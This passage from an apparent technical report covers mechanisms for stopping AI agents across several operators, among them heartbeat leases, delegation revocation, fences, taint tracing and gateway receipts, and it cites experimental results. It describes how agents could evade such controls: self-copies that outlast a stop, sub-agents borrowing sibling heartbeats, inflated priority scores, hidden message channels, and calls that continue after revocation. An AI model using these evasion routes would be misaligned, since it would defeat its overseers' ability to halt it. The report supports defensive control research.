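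The computing load is modest. A server that Deochake tested on one workstation handled about 18,000 authentications a second, with no real network involved. At that rate, 100,000 devices that all reconnected after an outage would take about six seconds to authenticate. Availability is the harder problem, because with 60-second leases, an outage of the renewal service lasting little more than a minute can halt the whole fleet.

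### Heartbeats attached to credentials

Deochake's scheme reduces the load by using one heartbeat for many agents. A parent agent, meaning one that has started others, signs a short statement every ten seconds and distributes it to them. Each of these sub-agents must attach a recent heartbeat to every request it makes. The service that receives the request checks that

- the heartbeat is recent enough;
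- the parent's signature on it is genuine;
- the sub-agent's credential belongs to that parent; and
- the sub-agent has signed a fresh random number from the service, so that nobody can reuse an old request.

For this the service needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. It can therefore refuse a sub-agent while cut off from everyone else. When operators shut the parent down, the heartbeats stop, and its sub-agents lose access within

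W ≤ W_max + Δh + ε

where W_max is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δh the interval between heartbeats and ε the difference between the parent's clock and the service's. The interval appears because the service measures age in whole intervals. With a maximum age of 30 seconds and an interval of 10, it accepts a heartbeat that is three intervals old and rejects one that is four, which gives 40 seconds plus clock error. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. When the service's clock was 30 seconds slow, the time rose to 70 seconds. A fast clock has the opposite effect and can make the service refuse healthy agents.

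Deochake also tested the scheme on five agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. After the parent was shut down, the agents made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds, then none. With ordinary one-hour access tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds of the test and could have continued for almost an hour. The paper's headline 90-fold improvement compares 40 seconds with a one-hour token. Compared with the five-minute certificates it also lists, the improvement is 7.5-fold. One stress test took 8.16 seconds against a stated limit of 8, which Deochake counts as a pass. The excess is small, but operators who need a firm limit should add a margin.

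This isolates the sub-agents but does not halt them. It also works only if the people who want to stop the parent can reach it. If a parent agent were running inside hospital group 1, it could still send heartbeats to its sub-agents there during the storm.

Deochake acknowledges that a thief with the parent's signing key could produce heartbeats indefinitely, and that services would have to learn of the theft over the network. Stopping a single sub-agent is less secure than the paper suggests. The parent is supposed to stop it by no longer sending it heartbeats, but all of a parent's sub-agents use the same heartbeat, so the excluded one could get a copy from another. Using a different heartbeat key for each group of agents that operators may need to stop separately would prevent this.

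In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests. A complete 40-second outage, however, would freeze every healthy agent, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work. One suggested remedy is to hand out heartbeats in advance. Deochake argues that this doesn't weaken safety, because the parent can change its key. But an offline service won't receive notice of the change, so an agent that already holds future heartbeats can keep using that service until they run out.

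*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the strictest design, which checks each protected action against a central record when it happens and refuses the action if no current record is available. This is in effect a lease of zero length. A stop does not have to wait for a lease to expire, but an agent cannot do protected work offline.

### Chips that need a licence to run

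Researchers proposed leases for AI hardware before anyone built them for agents. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro suggested processors that need a steady "crypto drip" of digital tokens to keep working. If the tokens expired quickly, their issuer could shut down every system that depended on them by cutting off the supply. They credit the idea to Anthony Aguirre, who wrote about it in 2022. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, describes chips that stop or slow down when their licence expires. It also warns that malicious people, or even misaligned AI systems, could use such a mechanism to disable computing infrastructure.

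*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) turned this into a firmware design. Each licence is a signed message that grants a chip an allowance of work, and the chip counts its work and halts when the allowance runs out. The design was meant to be ready within a year, ideally as an update to chips already sold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that people could handle the licence requests, so a chip would not need an internet connection.

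A fixed allowance of computation works well for limiting the training of large models, but it is a weaker limit on an agent, which may need little computing power to do harm. An allowance that lasts a day at full load lasts ten days at a tenth of that load. A licence that expires at a set time avoids this problem, but it requires the chip to have a clock that its owner can't slow down.

Hardware that meters work on the chip was not ready by April 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists it as needing research and development, citing a lack of functional prototypes. Ansari reports one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the mechanism. Nvidia's H100 processor already has counters that could meter work, but they were made for debugging, and software can access them too easily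 for them to restrain a hostile owner.

Existing leases run mostly in software. Metere's system adds a small USB device that holds the node's signing key and reports tampering, but the supervisor program still does the pausing, and a dishonest operator could try to disable that program.

### When stopping is dangerous

A device can't tell from a lapsed lease why renewals stopped. It has to respond the same way to a deliberate stop and a broken cable, and its designers must choose that response in advance.

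| Response when the lease lapses | If operators meant to stop the agent | If only the network failed | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed: the agent stops | It stops | A healthy service stops | The patients and staff who rely on the service |
| Fail open: the agent carries on | It carries on | Nothing changes | Everybody the agent can affect, including other operators' patients |
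| Reduced mode: a simpler function takes over | It loses its most dangerous abilities | Basic service continues | Staff, who take on the remaining work, and patients whose problems the simpler function misses |

Deochake considers failing closed the right default where a runaway agent could do irreversible harm. The rule for stopping under uncertainty supports this for some agents in the home-care service but not for others. As an invented example, suppose that a hospital's connection fails for more than a minute 12 times a year, and that operators deliberately let a lease lapse once every two years. When a lease lapses, the chance that the agent is dangerous is then 4% (0.5 of 12.5 lapses a year). That justifies halting the agent that changes patients' records if its dividing line is 1%, but not the alert agents, whose dividing line is 50%.

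With a 24-hour lease, perhaps one outage a year would last long enough for the lease to lapse. A third of lapses would then be deliberate, so a lapse would be better evidence of danger, but that evidence would arrive up to a day late.

For a hospital monitor, a reduced mode is usually better than shutting down completely or continuing as normal. The agent might normally compare many measurements, decide which patients need attention and update their records. When its lease lapses, a simple program could take over and sound an alarm at the bedside whenever heart rate or blood oxygen leaves a fixed range. It would have no language model and no access to the records. Staff would get more false alarms and would have to check patients more often, but a runaway agent could no longer alter anything.

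Metere's lease rules are a starting point because they always allow reversible actions and require a lease only for irreversible ones. A hospital would need to apply them carefully, since failing to sound an alarm may be irreversible. The simple fallback program also has to be outside the agent's control, and staff have to practise working with it. Otherwise, an attacker who can cut the connection can choose when the hospital finds out that its fallback doesn't work.

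### Peers that reorganise without a controller

If several devices lose contact with the outside but can still reach one another, they may need to coordinate their reduced modes. *Infrastructure-Aware Runtime Protection of Co-Deployed AI Services at the Industrial Edge* (Sathyavageeswaran, Nath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this in factories. One small computer on a production line may run several AI services, such as a torque controller and a camera inspection system. When these services overload the computer or its network, they often keep producing results from old data, and each looks healthy when monitored alone.

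Each service receives a score, updated continuously, for how urgently it needs protection. The score is a weighted sum of six measures:

- how much physical harm a bad output could do;
- how far the quality of its results has drifted;
- how old its input data are;
- how much strain its host has been under;
- how directly it controls machinery; and
- how few protective options the host has left.

The weights change with the kind of trouble, so old data count for more when the network is congested. As the score rises, the host first reserves processing time for the service, then alerts a person, and finally moves to a safe state. It may suspend less important services, switch the affected one to a reduced mode, or move it to another device. Services with the highest scores move first. One device coordinates the others, but each keeps enough information to take over if the coordinator fails.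 The devices need no common owner or central controller.

This would be a sensible way for a hospital cut off by a storm to keep alarms running while booking agents wait. But the scheme is still only a design. Sathyavageeswaran and colleagues report no measurements, and name a full hardware test under network, heat and memory stress as the next step. They also assume that every service reports its score honestly, so a runaway agent could exaggerate its importance and have healthy services suspended to make room for it.

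Moving services between devices can also let an agent outlast its lease if the move restarts the lease period. To prevent this, the receiving device would have to keep the original expiry time, and a new coordinator would need the expiry times of all the agents, which the design does not cover.

### A dishonest renewal service

Leases give great power to whoever renews them. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) treats the holder of a licence-signing key as the governing authority, whatever the official arrangements. If Cloud B alone renewed the home-care agents' leases, it could halt the whole service by letting them expire, without the three signatures that a stop order needs. It could also renew the lease of the agent that changes patients' records, keeping that agent running after the other operators had agreed to stop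 it.

Splitting renewal among several signers limits both abuses. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) mentions requiring signatures from some number of a larger group of "governors". For the seven operators, two of them faulty, that number is calculated as follows.

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop the agent | Honest operators that the faulty pair must deceive to keep it running | Effect if the faulty pair refuses to sign during the storm |
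|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | Renewals can continue |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | Renewals can continue |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | Renewals continue if all four reachable honest operators sign |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | Every lease lapses |

Requiring five signatures matches the rule that three operators can order a stop, because three refusals are enough to end a lease. Metere's system would also require five of seven coordinators. But if the faulty pair refuses to sign during the storm, the alert agents cannot get five signatures and go into reduced mode throughout the service. Requiring four signatures would keep those agents running, though five still makes sense for agents that can do irreversible harm.

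At the other extreme, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions licences that any one of several governments could issue. No single government could then switch off another country's chips by withholding a licence, but any one of them could keep a dangerous system running.

The signers do not have to approve 100,000 renewals separately. They can sign one heartbeat every few seconds for a whole group of devices, but then they cannot stop one device without stopping the whole group.

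A coordinator that withholds its vote is also hard to punish, because it leaves no evidence. When two of the four coordinators in Metere's tests refused to cooperate with the honest pair, renewals ended and all 16 processes in the job paused. The system expelled nobody, and the job had to wait for a person to intervene. When two coordinators instead signed conflicting statements, their signatures were proof, and the system expelled them.

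A service that grants too much leaves signed leases as evidence, but those leases remain valid on any device that is offline. A dishonest service that expected to lose its role could issue year-long leases. Each device should therefore refuse any lease longer than a maximum the operators agreed on in advance, as Metere's coordinators do, and any lease that starts in the future.

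## What to stop when agents have delegated work and shared data

Stop orders and leases both apply to agents that somebody has named. In the home-care example, Cloud A halted the agent that was changing patients' records and asked its partners to stop everything connected with that agent. The partners can't act on the request until they know which agents it covers.

Suppose the halted agent was a planner that had already started an agent at hospital group 1 to book nurses' visits and given that agent permission to change the visit calendar. The planner had also written a false blood-pressure reading into the shared records at Cloud B, where one of hospital group 2's alert agents read it. Halting the planner leaves the booking agent with its permission and the alert agent with the false reading.

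These problems need different remedies. The booking agent has authority from the planner but may never have received false data. The alert agent has the false data, but its authority comes from hospital group 2, so a search of the planner's delegations would not find it. Operators therefore need one record of who gave authority to whom and another of which agent read what.

### Withdrawing one delegation

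An operator that revokes the booking agent's whole credential also cancels any permissions that other agents gave it. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes revoking a single delegation instead. It represents agents as points in a graph and delegations as arrows between them. The graph starts from one or more roots, sources of authority that every operator recognises. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of delegations leads to it from a root.

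Write reach(G) for the set of agents that such a path reaches in graph G. If somebody withdraws delegation e, the agents that lose authority are

T = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

These are the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it.

As a small example, let the home-care service be the root, with six delegations:

- from the service to the planner at Cloud A;
- from the service to a scheduler at hospital group 1;
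- from the planner to a records agent at Cloud B;
- from the planner to the booking agent at hospital group 1;
- from the scheduler to the same booking agent; and
- from the booking agent to a reminder agent at the device maker.

| Delegations withdrawn | Agents that lose authority |
|---|---|
| Planner to booking agent | None |
| Scheduler to booking agent | None |
| Planner to booking agent and scheduler to booking agent, at once | Booking agent, reminder agent |
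| Service to planner | Planner, records agent |
| Service to planner and scheduler to booking agent, at once | Planner, records agent, booking agent, reminder agent |

The booking agent has delegations from two parents, so it can keep running if either delegation is withdrawn. If operators worked out the effect of each withdrawal separately and added up the results, they would conclude that withdrawing both stops no agents, and the booking agent would keep running with no valid authority. Liu and colleagues tried 39,991 sets of two to four simultaneous withdrawals on random graphs, and this method missed at least one agent that should have been stopped in about 21% of cases. Each node should therefore keep a growing list of withdrawn delegations and recalculate which agents to stop from the whole list whenever it changes.

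Two simpler rules would stop either too many agents or too few. Stopping everything below a withdrawn delegation would halt the booking and reminder agents as soon as the planner's delegation was withdrawn, even though the scheduler's was still in force. Stopping only the agents in one operator's own registry would miss the reminder agent at the device maker, even after the booking agent had lost both delegations.

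VERA lets each party check a revocation without asking a central service. The delegating agent's operator signs each delegation, and the receiving agent's operator signs a complete list of the delegations that its agent has accepted. The operators also sign a roster of all the agents with authority. Anybody who claims that a withdrawal stops certain agents must then supply

- a path of valid delegations from a root to each agent that survives;
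- the complete signed list for each agent that stops, in which any delegation still in force comes from another agent that also stops; and
- a match between the roster and the two groups combined.

Without the complete lists, a dishonest operator could stop a healthy agent by leaving out the delegation that gives it authority. Checking a proof for 2,000 agents took about 0.46 seconds, most of it spent on signatures.

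In the main test, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. The repeats were deterministic, so 25 is a fairer sample size than 500. In 13 of the 25, an agent had more than one parent. Stopping everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the right result for 35.7% of 1,960 withdrawals, and stopping only agents in the same operator's registry did so for 49%. VERA was right every time, but this is weak evidence for the design because VERA's own rule defines the right answer. VERA also rejected all 760 attempted attacks, which used unauthorised signers or left out delegations, and this is better evidence.

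VERA does not cover the delivery of revocations or operators that sign contradictory evidence. Because VERA requires only one path, a faulty operator whose own agents hold authority could also keep a runaway agent authorised by signing a new delegation to it. A stop order against an agent that operators believe is dangerous should therefore name that agent directly. VERA is more useful for deciding what happens to the agents around it, which nobody has accused of anything.

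### Work that is already on its way

The planner may have left behind work that can run without it. Suppose it put a job in hospital group 1's queue that will cancel Friday's visits at midnight. Even if Cloud A asks the planner to stop, receives an acknowledgement, revokes the planner's credential and sees its process exit, the queue will still run the job at midnight.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, define a stricter condition that they call root-scoped quiescence. Once a task's authorisation has ended, no work that relies on it can still cause a protected action, meaning an action on a list that the operators have agreed to control. They must also have accounted for every relevant action that services accepted before the stop took effect there. The condition concerns one source of authority, so work with a different, valid authorisation can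 continue. The protocol has four main steps:

1. A ledger retires the authorisation, so nobody can use it to start new work or pass on permissions. The same entry freezes a list of messages that agents have already sent under it.
2. Each service that can carry out a protected action sets up a fence, and from then on rejects any action that relies on the retired authorisation. It issues a receipt for each relevant action that it accepted earlier.
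3. The operators find everything that could still use the old authority, such as queued jobs, timers, reservations and credentials passed to other agents. Each item must end, become unable to act, or switch to another valid authorisation.
4. They match every message on the frozen list with one outcome: accepted, rejected or expired.

Matching messages is necessary because two operators can both report truthfully and still miss a message in transit. Hospital group 1 might check its incoming queue just before the midnight job arrives, and Cloud A might check its outgoing queue just after the job has left. Both would report finding nothing.

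A shared agent needs more care than it gets in VERA, where it survives if another path exists. Suppose the booking agent is carrying out the planner's job when the planner loses its authority. If the booking agent carried on because the scheduler also authorises it, the planner's job would continue under the scheduler's name. Zhu and Wang require an explicit switch, in which the service decides again whether the scheduler's authorisation permits exactly the remaining work. They also cover jobs that need two approvals at once, which VERA's rule excludes. A job that needs approval from both the planner and the scheduler can't continue on the scheduler's approval alone.

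The protocol can report that a task is quiescent, that it is not, or that the evidence is insufficient. A time-out never counts as success. With hospital group 1 offline, the operators would have to report insufficient evidence, or that the task is not quiescent if they already knew of active work. They would keep the fences in place in either case.

The tests cover 17 cases with a real worker process but no outside services. In each of the main comparisons, the worker had already scheduled an action before the attempt to stop it. Cancellation alone let the action through in both trials, even though the worker had acknowledged the request. Retiring the authorisation without a fence also let the action through in its one trial. With a fence, the service rejected the action in both trials. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 altered records of them.

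These trials show why a fence is necessary, but they don't show that real queues and cloud services can provide one. If a service offers no fence and can't list its unfinished work, the result remains uncertain even if everyone else follows the protocol. The safety proof also assumes that services don't fabricate evidence. Cloud B, which falsely claims to have revoked the planner's credentials, could also falsely claim to have set up a fence.

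### Agents that replace or copy themselves

Some agents edit their own code or launch modified copies of themselves, so an order to stop one version may not cover its successors. In their later work on self-modifying agents, Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and launches two copies. If each copy inherits the original's permissions, the two can spend 200 units together without either exceeding its limit.

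Copies of an agent can also combine permissions that the original was not allowed to combine. The original might have permission to read patients' data and to write to an outside supplier, but not to send that data to the supplier. If one copy keeps the reading permission and another keeps the writing permission, together they may be able to send the data to the supplier, and checking each copy separately would not reveal this.

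Zhu and Wang propose a ledger that treats all versions of an agent as one family and splits permissions between copies instead of duplicating them. If the original has spent 30 of its 100 units, its two copies can share at most 70. Suppose one copy receives 40 and spends 15. If its owner then restores the original code, the restored version can have at most 25 units, because restoring old code doesn't restore spent units. When one version replaces another, the ledger retires the old one and activates the new one in a single step, so a crash can't leave both with permission to act.

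Each version carries identifiers for all its ancestors, so when operators cut off an ancestor, services that check the ledger refuse all its descendants, including any that were offline when the order went out. The order should name the version where the problem began. If it names a later one, it misses other copies from the same faulty version, and if it names an earlier one, it may halt healthy relatives. A healthy descendant can continue only with a new grant of authority from outside the family, and only once no member of the family is still active.

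The prototype gave the expected result for 32 test decisions, each run through two interfaces. It also passed 16 tests in which the system crashed at different points and 32 tests in which requests competed. Zhu and Wang connected it to one agent from each of two public self-modifying systems, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and it reproduced the same decisions. Two agents are only a small test of how agents change themselves in practice. The prototype does not verify public-key signatures, and the design does not allow an agent to combine authority from two parent versions. The rules apply only at services that check the ledger, so an unregistered copy could still use a stolen password elsewhere.

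Tracing ancestry also misses agents that use data left by unrelated agents. In the July incident, agents built on a different model reused key material that earlier agents had left behind. Cutting off the earlier agents' descendants would not have reached them, but a record of which agents had read the key might have identified them.

### Tracing what agents have read

The AIRLOCK prototype keeps such a record. Zhan and colleagues built it for faults that spread when one agent reads another's output, as hospital group 2's alert agent did. In a smart-home test, an agent wrote a wrong entry into a schedule, and an assistant read it. By the time the alert came, the fault had typically reached 15 of 81 tasks and caused seven wrong lamp commands, with 13 more to come. Agents had issued almost none of the commands that were still preventable, so clearing a queue of pending commands would have stopped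 few of them.

AIRLOCK handles such a fault as follows:

1. Software at each site logs every message, reading or writing of shared data, and outside action. Agents have to go through this software because they don't hold the device passwords themselves. The sites send their logs to a central coordinator, which builds a graph of what influenced what. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, the software at its site assumes that it used everything it received.
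2. When an alert names a bad output, the coordinator traces forward. It marks every task that read the bad output as tainted, then every task that read those tasks' outputs after they became tainted, and so on. A task that read a document before the error entered it stays clean.
3. By default, AIRLOCK then applies full quarantine. It pauses every tainted agent, holds tainted files and pending actions, and withdraws the agents' permission to act outside.
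4. When quarantine would stop too much useful work, AIRLOCK can calculate a minimum cut instead. This is the cheapest set of containment actions that blocks every route from tainted work to a protected action. The cost is an estimate of the healthy work that each containment action would interrupt.
5. AIRLOCK puts the cut in force, with extra temporary holds where there is little time or a check has failed. This is the fence. It keeps the holds until every site involved has confirmed them and the coordinator has read the logs up to those confirmations.
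6. The coordinator recalculates the cut with any newly discovered taint. Only after the sites have confirmed the new cut does it release the holds that are no longer necessary.

The calculation of the cut includes deadlines, because a hold that arrives after a lamp has switched on achieves nothing. AIRLOCK counts a containment action only if

t + β + L < d

where t is the current time, β the time allowed for planning, L the time the site is expected to need to apply the order, and d the earliest time at which the harmful action could happen. The standard settings allow 0.05 seconds for planning and 0.4 seconds for the site. A hold would therefore count against a command due in two seconds but not against one due in 0.3 seconds.

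Such estimates can be wrong. At the busiest site, about one confirmation in a hundred took 2.3 seconds or longer, so the fence waits for confirmations instead of relying on the expected delay. In a simplified model of the protocol, leaving out the labels that hold new actions by possibly tainted agents allowed harmful actions through in 31 of 400 runs, while the complete protocol allowed none.

If an alert reports only a symptom, such as a wrong lamp command, AIRLOCK can also trace backward to find likely causes. In all 36 tests, it ranked the symptom itself first and the true source second. Starting containment from the symptom worked in 27 tests but failed in the nine where the source had also fed other branches.

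### How AIRLOCK compared with other controls

Zhan and colleagues report 1,832 runs on a testbed, 161 smart-home runs with language models and real lamps, and 24,266 simulated runs. These totals include runs of other methods and runs without containment, so they are not counts of AIRLOCK's successes.

One set of tests compared AIRLOCK with the controls in LangGraph and in A2A, Google's protocol and toolkit for communication between agents. The table covers faults in the content that agents passed on. "Healthy work" is unaffected work that the response put at risk.

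| Control | Runs with no harmful protected action after the alert | Healthy work kept without repeating it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: block the faulty agent's output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: block and resume | 6 of 18 | 68 percentage points below AIRLOCK's minimum cut in paired runs |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
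| LangGraph: return to an earlier state and rerun | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| AIRLOCK: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| AIRLOCK: minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. LangGraph's rerun eventually completed a median of 100% of the healthy work, but it repeated 25 outside actions. A repeated lamp command may be harmless, but a repeated payment or drug order might not be.

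The results support tracing more strongly than they support the minimum-cut calculation. Across 48 matched runs, the minimum cut kept only 4.3 percentage points more healthy work than quarantine, a difference that could be due to chance. A simpler method that picked containment actions one at a time also contained every fault in the main tests and kept as much work at the median. The calculation mattered more when tainted agents kept starting new tasks at the maximum rate tested. In those ten runs, quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work and the minimum cut kept all of it. The evidence for including deadlines is weak, because ignoring them caused a harmful action in only one of 12 runs with a four-second delay.

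In the smart-home runs, agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. In every run with a fault, the agent that read a false booking acted on it. Neither AIRLOCK method allowed a wrong lamp command or announcement after the alert. AIRLOCK held 704 lamp commands, and none of them reached a lamp. When the false booking affected the whole plan, quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while the minimum cut let the assistant answer five of them correctly.

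Keeping an assistant available doesn't always help. In the other smart-home test, when the alert came late, the assistant had already stored the wrong schedule in its memory. The minimum cut stopped its lamp commands but let it keep answering, and none of its 45 answers was correct. Zhan and colleagues had not listed answers as protected actions. In the home-care service, a wrong answer to a nurse could do as much harm as a wrong command, so the operators would have to protect answers too. The minimum cut would then interrupt much more of the service.

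In most of the comparisons, the researchers also told AIRLOCK exactly which output was faulty, so the results measure containment after somebody has correctly found the source. AIRLOCK's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in a separate test, but these were agents exceeding their permissions or time limits. An agent can report a plausible but false blood-pressure reading without exceeding either.

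Tracing can also mark too much as tainted, because it records what an agent read but not whether the reading changed its work. In a trial with three coding assistants, three outdated pieces of text led AIRLOCK to mark 11 of 22 entries on a shared board as tainted. An agent that read a tainted document to correct it became tainted too. In home care, a person would need a way to declare a corrected record clean.

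The main testbed had only three sites on two computers with very short network delays. When Zhan and colleagues tried 16 to 63 sites, the coordinator fell behind on reading the logs, and only one of 22 runs avoided harmful actions after the alert. AIRLOCK did not falsely report containment in any of these runs.

### If an operator falsifies its log

AIRLOCK assumes that the coordinator, the software at every site, and the broker that carries messages between sites are all honest. It accepts logs as the sites report them. It also doesn't cover agents that adapt to evade it, such as one that hides a message in a channel the site doesn't monitor. One company might accept these assumptions for its own machines, but seven operators that distrust one another can't, especially when Cloud B is already lying, as in the example.

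| Part of AIRLOCK | What a false log could do | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Record of what agents read | Hide a transfer, invent one or change its time | Entries that an honest operator made at its own end |
| Forward tracing | Miss tainted agents, or mark healthy ones as tainted | Tracing between honest operators |
| Full quarantine | Leave tainted agents running, or halt healthy ones | Holds on agents that honest operators can identify |
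| Minimum cut | Leave an unrecorded route open | The calculation itself, if the graph allows for hidden routes |
| Confirmation and release | Make the coordinator lift holds too early | Fences at honest operators' services, as long as nobody lifts them |

The two ends of a transfer can each have a log, so the record need not depend on the operator between them. Cloud A's log records that the planner wrote the false reading, and hospital group 2's log records that its alert agent read it. AIRLOCK gives each version of a document an identifier calculated from its content, so the operators could match the two entries even if Cloud B deleted its own. Matching fails if Cloud B rewrites the document before passing it on, because the identifier changes. It also fails when both ends are inside Cloud B.

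One operator's log may also show a transfer that the other's does not. If the operators act on either party's word, a dishonest operator can get a healthy agent halted by inventing a transfer. Requiring both logs to match would let that operator protect a runaway agent by leaving the transfer out of its log. A sensible compromise would be to accept one party's word for a short, reversible hold and require more evidence to extend it.

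The safest way to handle Cloud B is to treat it as a single tainted agent. The other operators would assume that anything it received may have affected anything it later sent. They could calculate a cut around Cloud B without knowing what happened inside it, and enforce the cut at their own gateways. But every patient record Cloud B supplies would then be suspect, and hospital staff might have to work from older copies until somebody had checked the current ones.

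The operators would also have to replace the coordinator, since whoever ran it could ignore logs or send false orders. Each operator could instead collect all the logs and do the tracing itself. Honest operators with the same complete logs should get the same result, because AIRLOCK's stricter method of combining logs doesn't depend on the order in which they arrive. AIRLOCK currently authenticates its commands with shared-secret codes. Separate operators would need signed orders instead, and nobody has tested a version with these changes.

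Lifting holds is the weakest step. If Cloud B falsely confirms a hold, the coordinator may conclude that the fault is contained and release holds at other sites. To guard against this, honest operators could lift a hold that protects their own services only if doing so would be safe even if Cloud B had confirmed nothing. More healthy work would then have to wait, and the minimum cut would lose much of its advantage over quarantine.

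### Revoked facts in an agent's memory

Bad data may remain in an agent's memory even after operators have blocked its actions. AIRLOCK does not remove this data, as the smart-home assistant's 45 wrong answers illustrate. Marking a fact as out of date may not help either.

Many agent memory systems keep old facts and mark them invalid, so people can check the history. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether this mark stops an agent from using them. They gave five systems an old policy that permitted something harmful and a newer one that prohibited it. For example, the old policy might let one reviewer approve a software release. They asked each system an ordinary question, passed what it returned to a language model, and recorded whether the model chose the safe action. The study covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each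 combination of scenario and model.

No system enforced revocation in every case, and the failures took three forms:

- The system never recorded that the old policy had ended. This happened with mem0 when it had to work out the change from ordinary text.
- The system recorded the change but did not pass the mark on to the application, as with Zep.
- The mark was visible, but the search returned the old policy anyway, as Graphiti does by default.

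Two of the systems returned both the old policy and its replacement, and ranked the old one higher in every scenario. The models chose the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. They received only the text of the two policies, without any indication of which was current. Checking where a record came from would not have helped, because the organisation itself had written the old policy.

Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks each record when an agent reads it and withholds those it can identify as revoked or in conflict with a replacement. The guard worked when there was a visible revocation mark or the facts clearly contradicted each other, but it can't reliably detect a revoked fact without either.

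In the home-care service, hospital group 2 might have told its agents to accept changes from Cloud A's planner. The group withdraws that instruction after the incident, but the alert agent may still retrieve it from memory. If the agent's access to patients' records is limited only by the instructions it remembers, the old instruction could let it accept the planner's changes again. The records service should therefore check the current permissions itself before it accepts a change. Before staff sign a resume order, they should also remove or block the false reading and the old instruction, and keep copies for investigators where the agent can't read them.

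## How one operator can check that another has stopped

Even when operators agree on exactly what to stop, they may still have to rely on one another's reports that it has stopped. Cloud A's report that it has "stopped the planner" could mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence: it received the order, it applied the order, work already under way has ended, or no other copy of the planner is running.

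| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator received the order | A signed receipt that names the order | Nobody has acted on it |
| The operator applied the order | A receipt from each enforcement point, or a signed report from the machine's hardware | The agent's unfinished work may still take effect |
| Work under way has ended | Records from the services where that work would take effect | A service that nobody listed may accept it |
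| No other copy is running | Reports from every machine that could hold a copy, and a search for undeclared machines | The search may have missed a machine |

To show that work under way has ended, operators need the kind of accounting that Zhu and Wang require for quiescence. A task that an agent has only proposed requires less accounting, because the operator can often discard it.

Inspecting only Cloud A's machines can't show that no other copy of the planner is running, because they could look the same whether or not the planner had copied itself to a rented server last week. Even a company searching its own machines can miss a copy, as OpenAI did in July with a saved version of its model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns, citing research by Anthropic, that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

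Keeping an inventory of agents helps. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises organisations to list all their agents and divide them into small groups. But an inventory covers only registered agents, so the seven operators will often have to settle for the weaker claim that no copy of the planner can use the services they control. They can check this themselves because it depends on their own enforcement points.

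### Receipts from gateways

An acknowledgement is easy to mistake for proof that a stop has taken effect. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu and colleagues divide the progress of a revocation into six stages:

- **C0:** the issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** the issuer's system queues a signed message about it.
- **C2:** the receiver acknowledges the message.
- **C3:** the receiver checks the message and stores it.
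- **C4:** every gateway that might accept the permission starts refusing it and sends a receipt.
- **C5:** no protected action gets through any of those gateways during a set period.

Write e for the permission, G(e) for the gateways that might accept it and W for the period of observation. The revocation is complete when

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) ∧ C4(g, e) ∧ C5(g, e, W), for every gateway g in G(e)

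Liu and colleagues prove that evidence from the first four stages, C0 to C3, isn't enough to tell whether an agent has been stopped. They compare two cases in which the receiver stores the same message. In one, the receiver passes the message to every gateway, and they all refuse the agent. In the other, the connection to one gateway fails, and that gateway lets an action through. The evidence from C0 to C3 is the same in both cases, so no rule based only on that evidence can always give the right answer.

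Their main test reproduced the second case on 16 cloud machines. Two receivers each served four gateways, and a test program sent 225 calls that tried to create files or database entries. After a normal revocation, the gateways refused all of them. The researchers then blocked only the connections from one receiver to its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each revocation, but its gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, and every call took effect. When the researchers restored the connections, the gateways refused everything again. They repeated the sequence 30 times, then 30 more times on a separate set of machines, with identical results.

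The 49.8% failure rate reflects how the researchers divided the calls between the gateways, so it doesn't estimate how often real revocations fail. The 60 repetitions add little evidence about the rate because the design fixed the outcome in advance. But they show that an acknowledgement can be truthful even when half the gateways have not applied the revocation.

Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that could react to refusals, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. They revoked its permission after its first call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and none succeeded. When the revocation did not reach them, the agent made 344 further calls and changed files or data 145 times. A refused agent seems to give up sooner, though the test covered only one model and ten tasks. The agent completed only 4 of all 60 runs successfully, so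 the figures mostly show what it attempted.

To apply the six stages, Liu and colleagues built a monitor that sets the gateways, the expected calls and the observation period in advance. It reports a revocation as complete, partly enforced, uncertain or violated. A late receipt can't cancel a violation. In eight test cases, only one revocation was complete. Counting a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it gave seven false answers, and relying on gateway receipts alone gave five. The monitor gave none, but the researchers had written the cases to test it.

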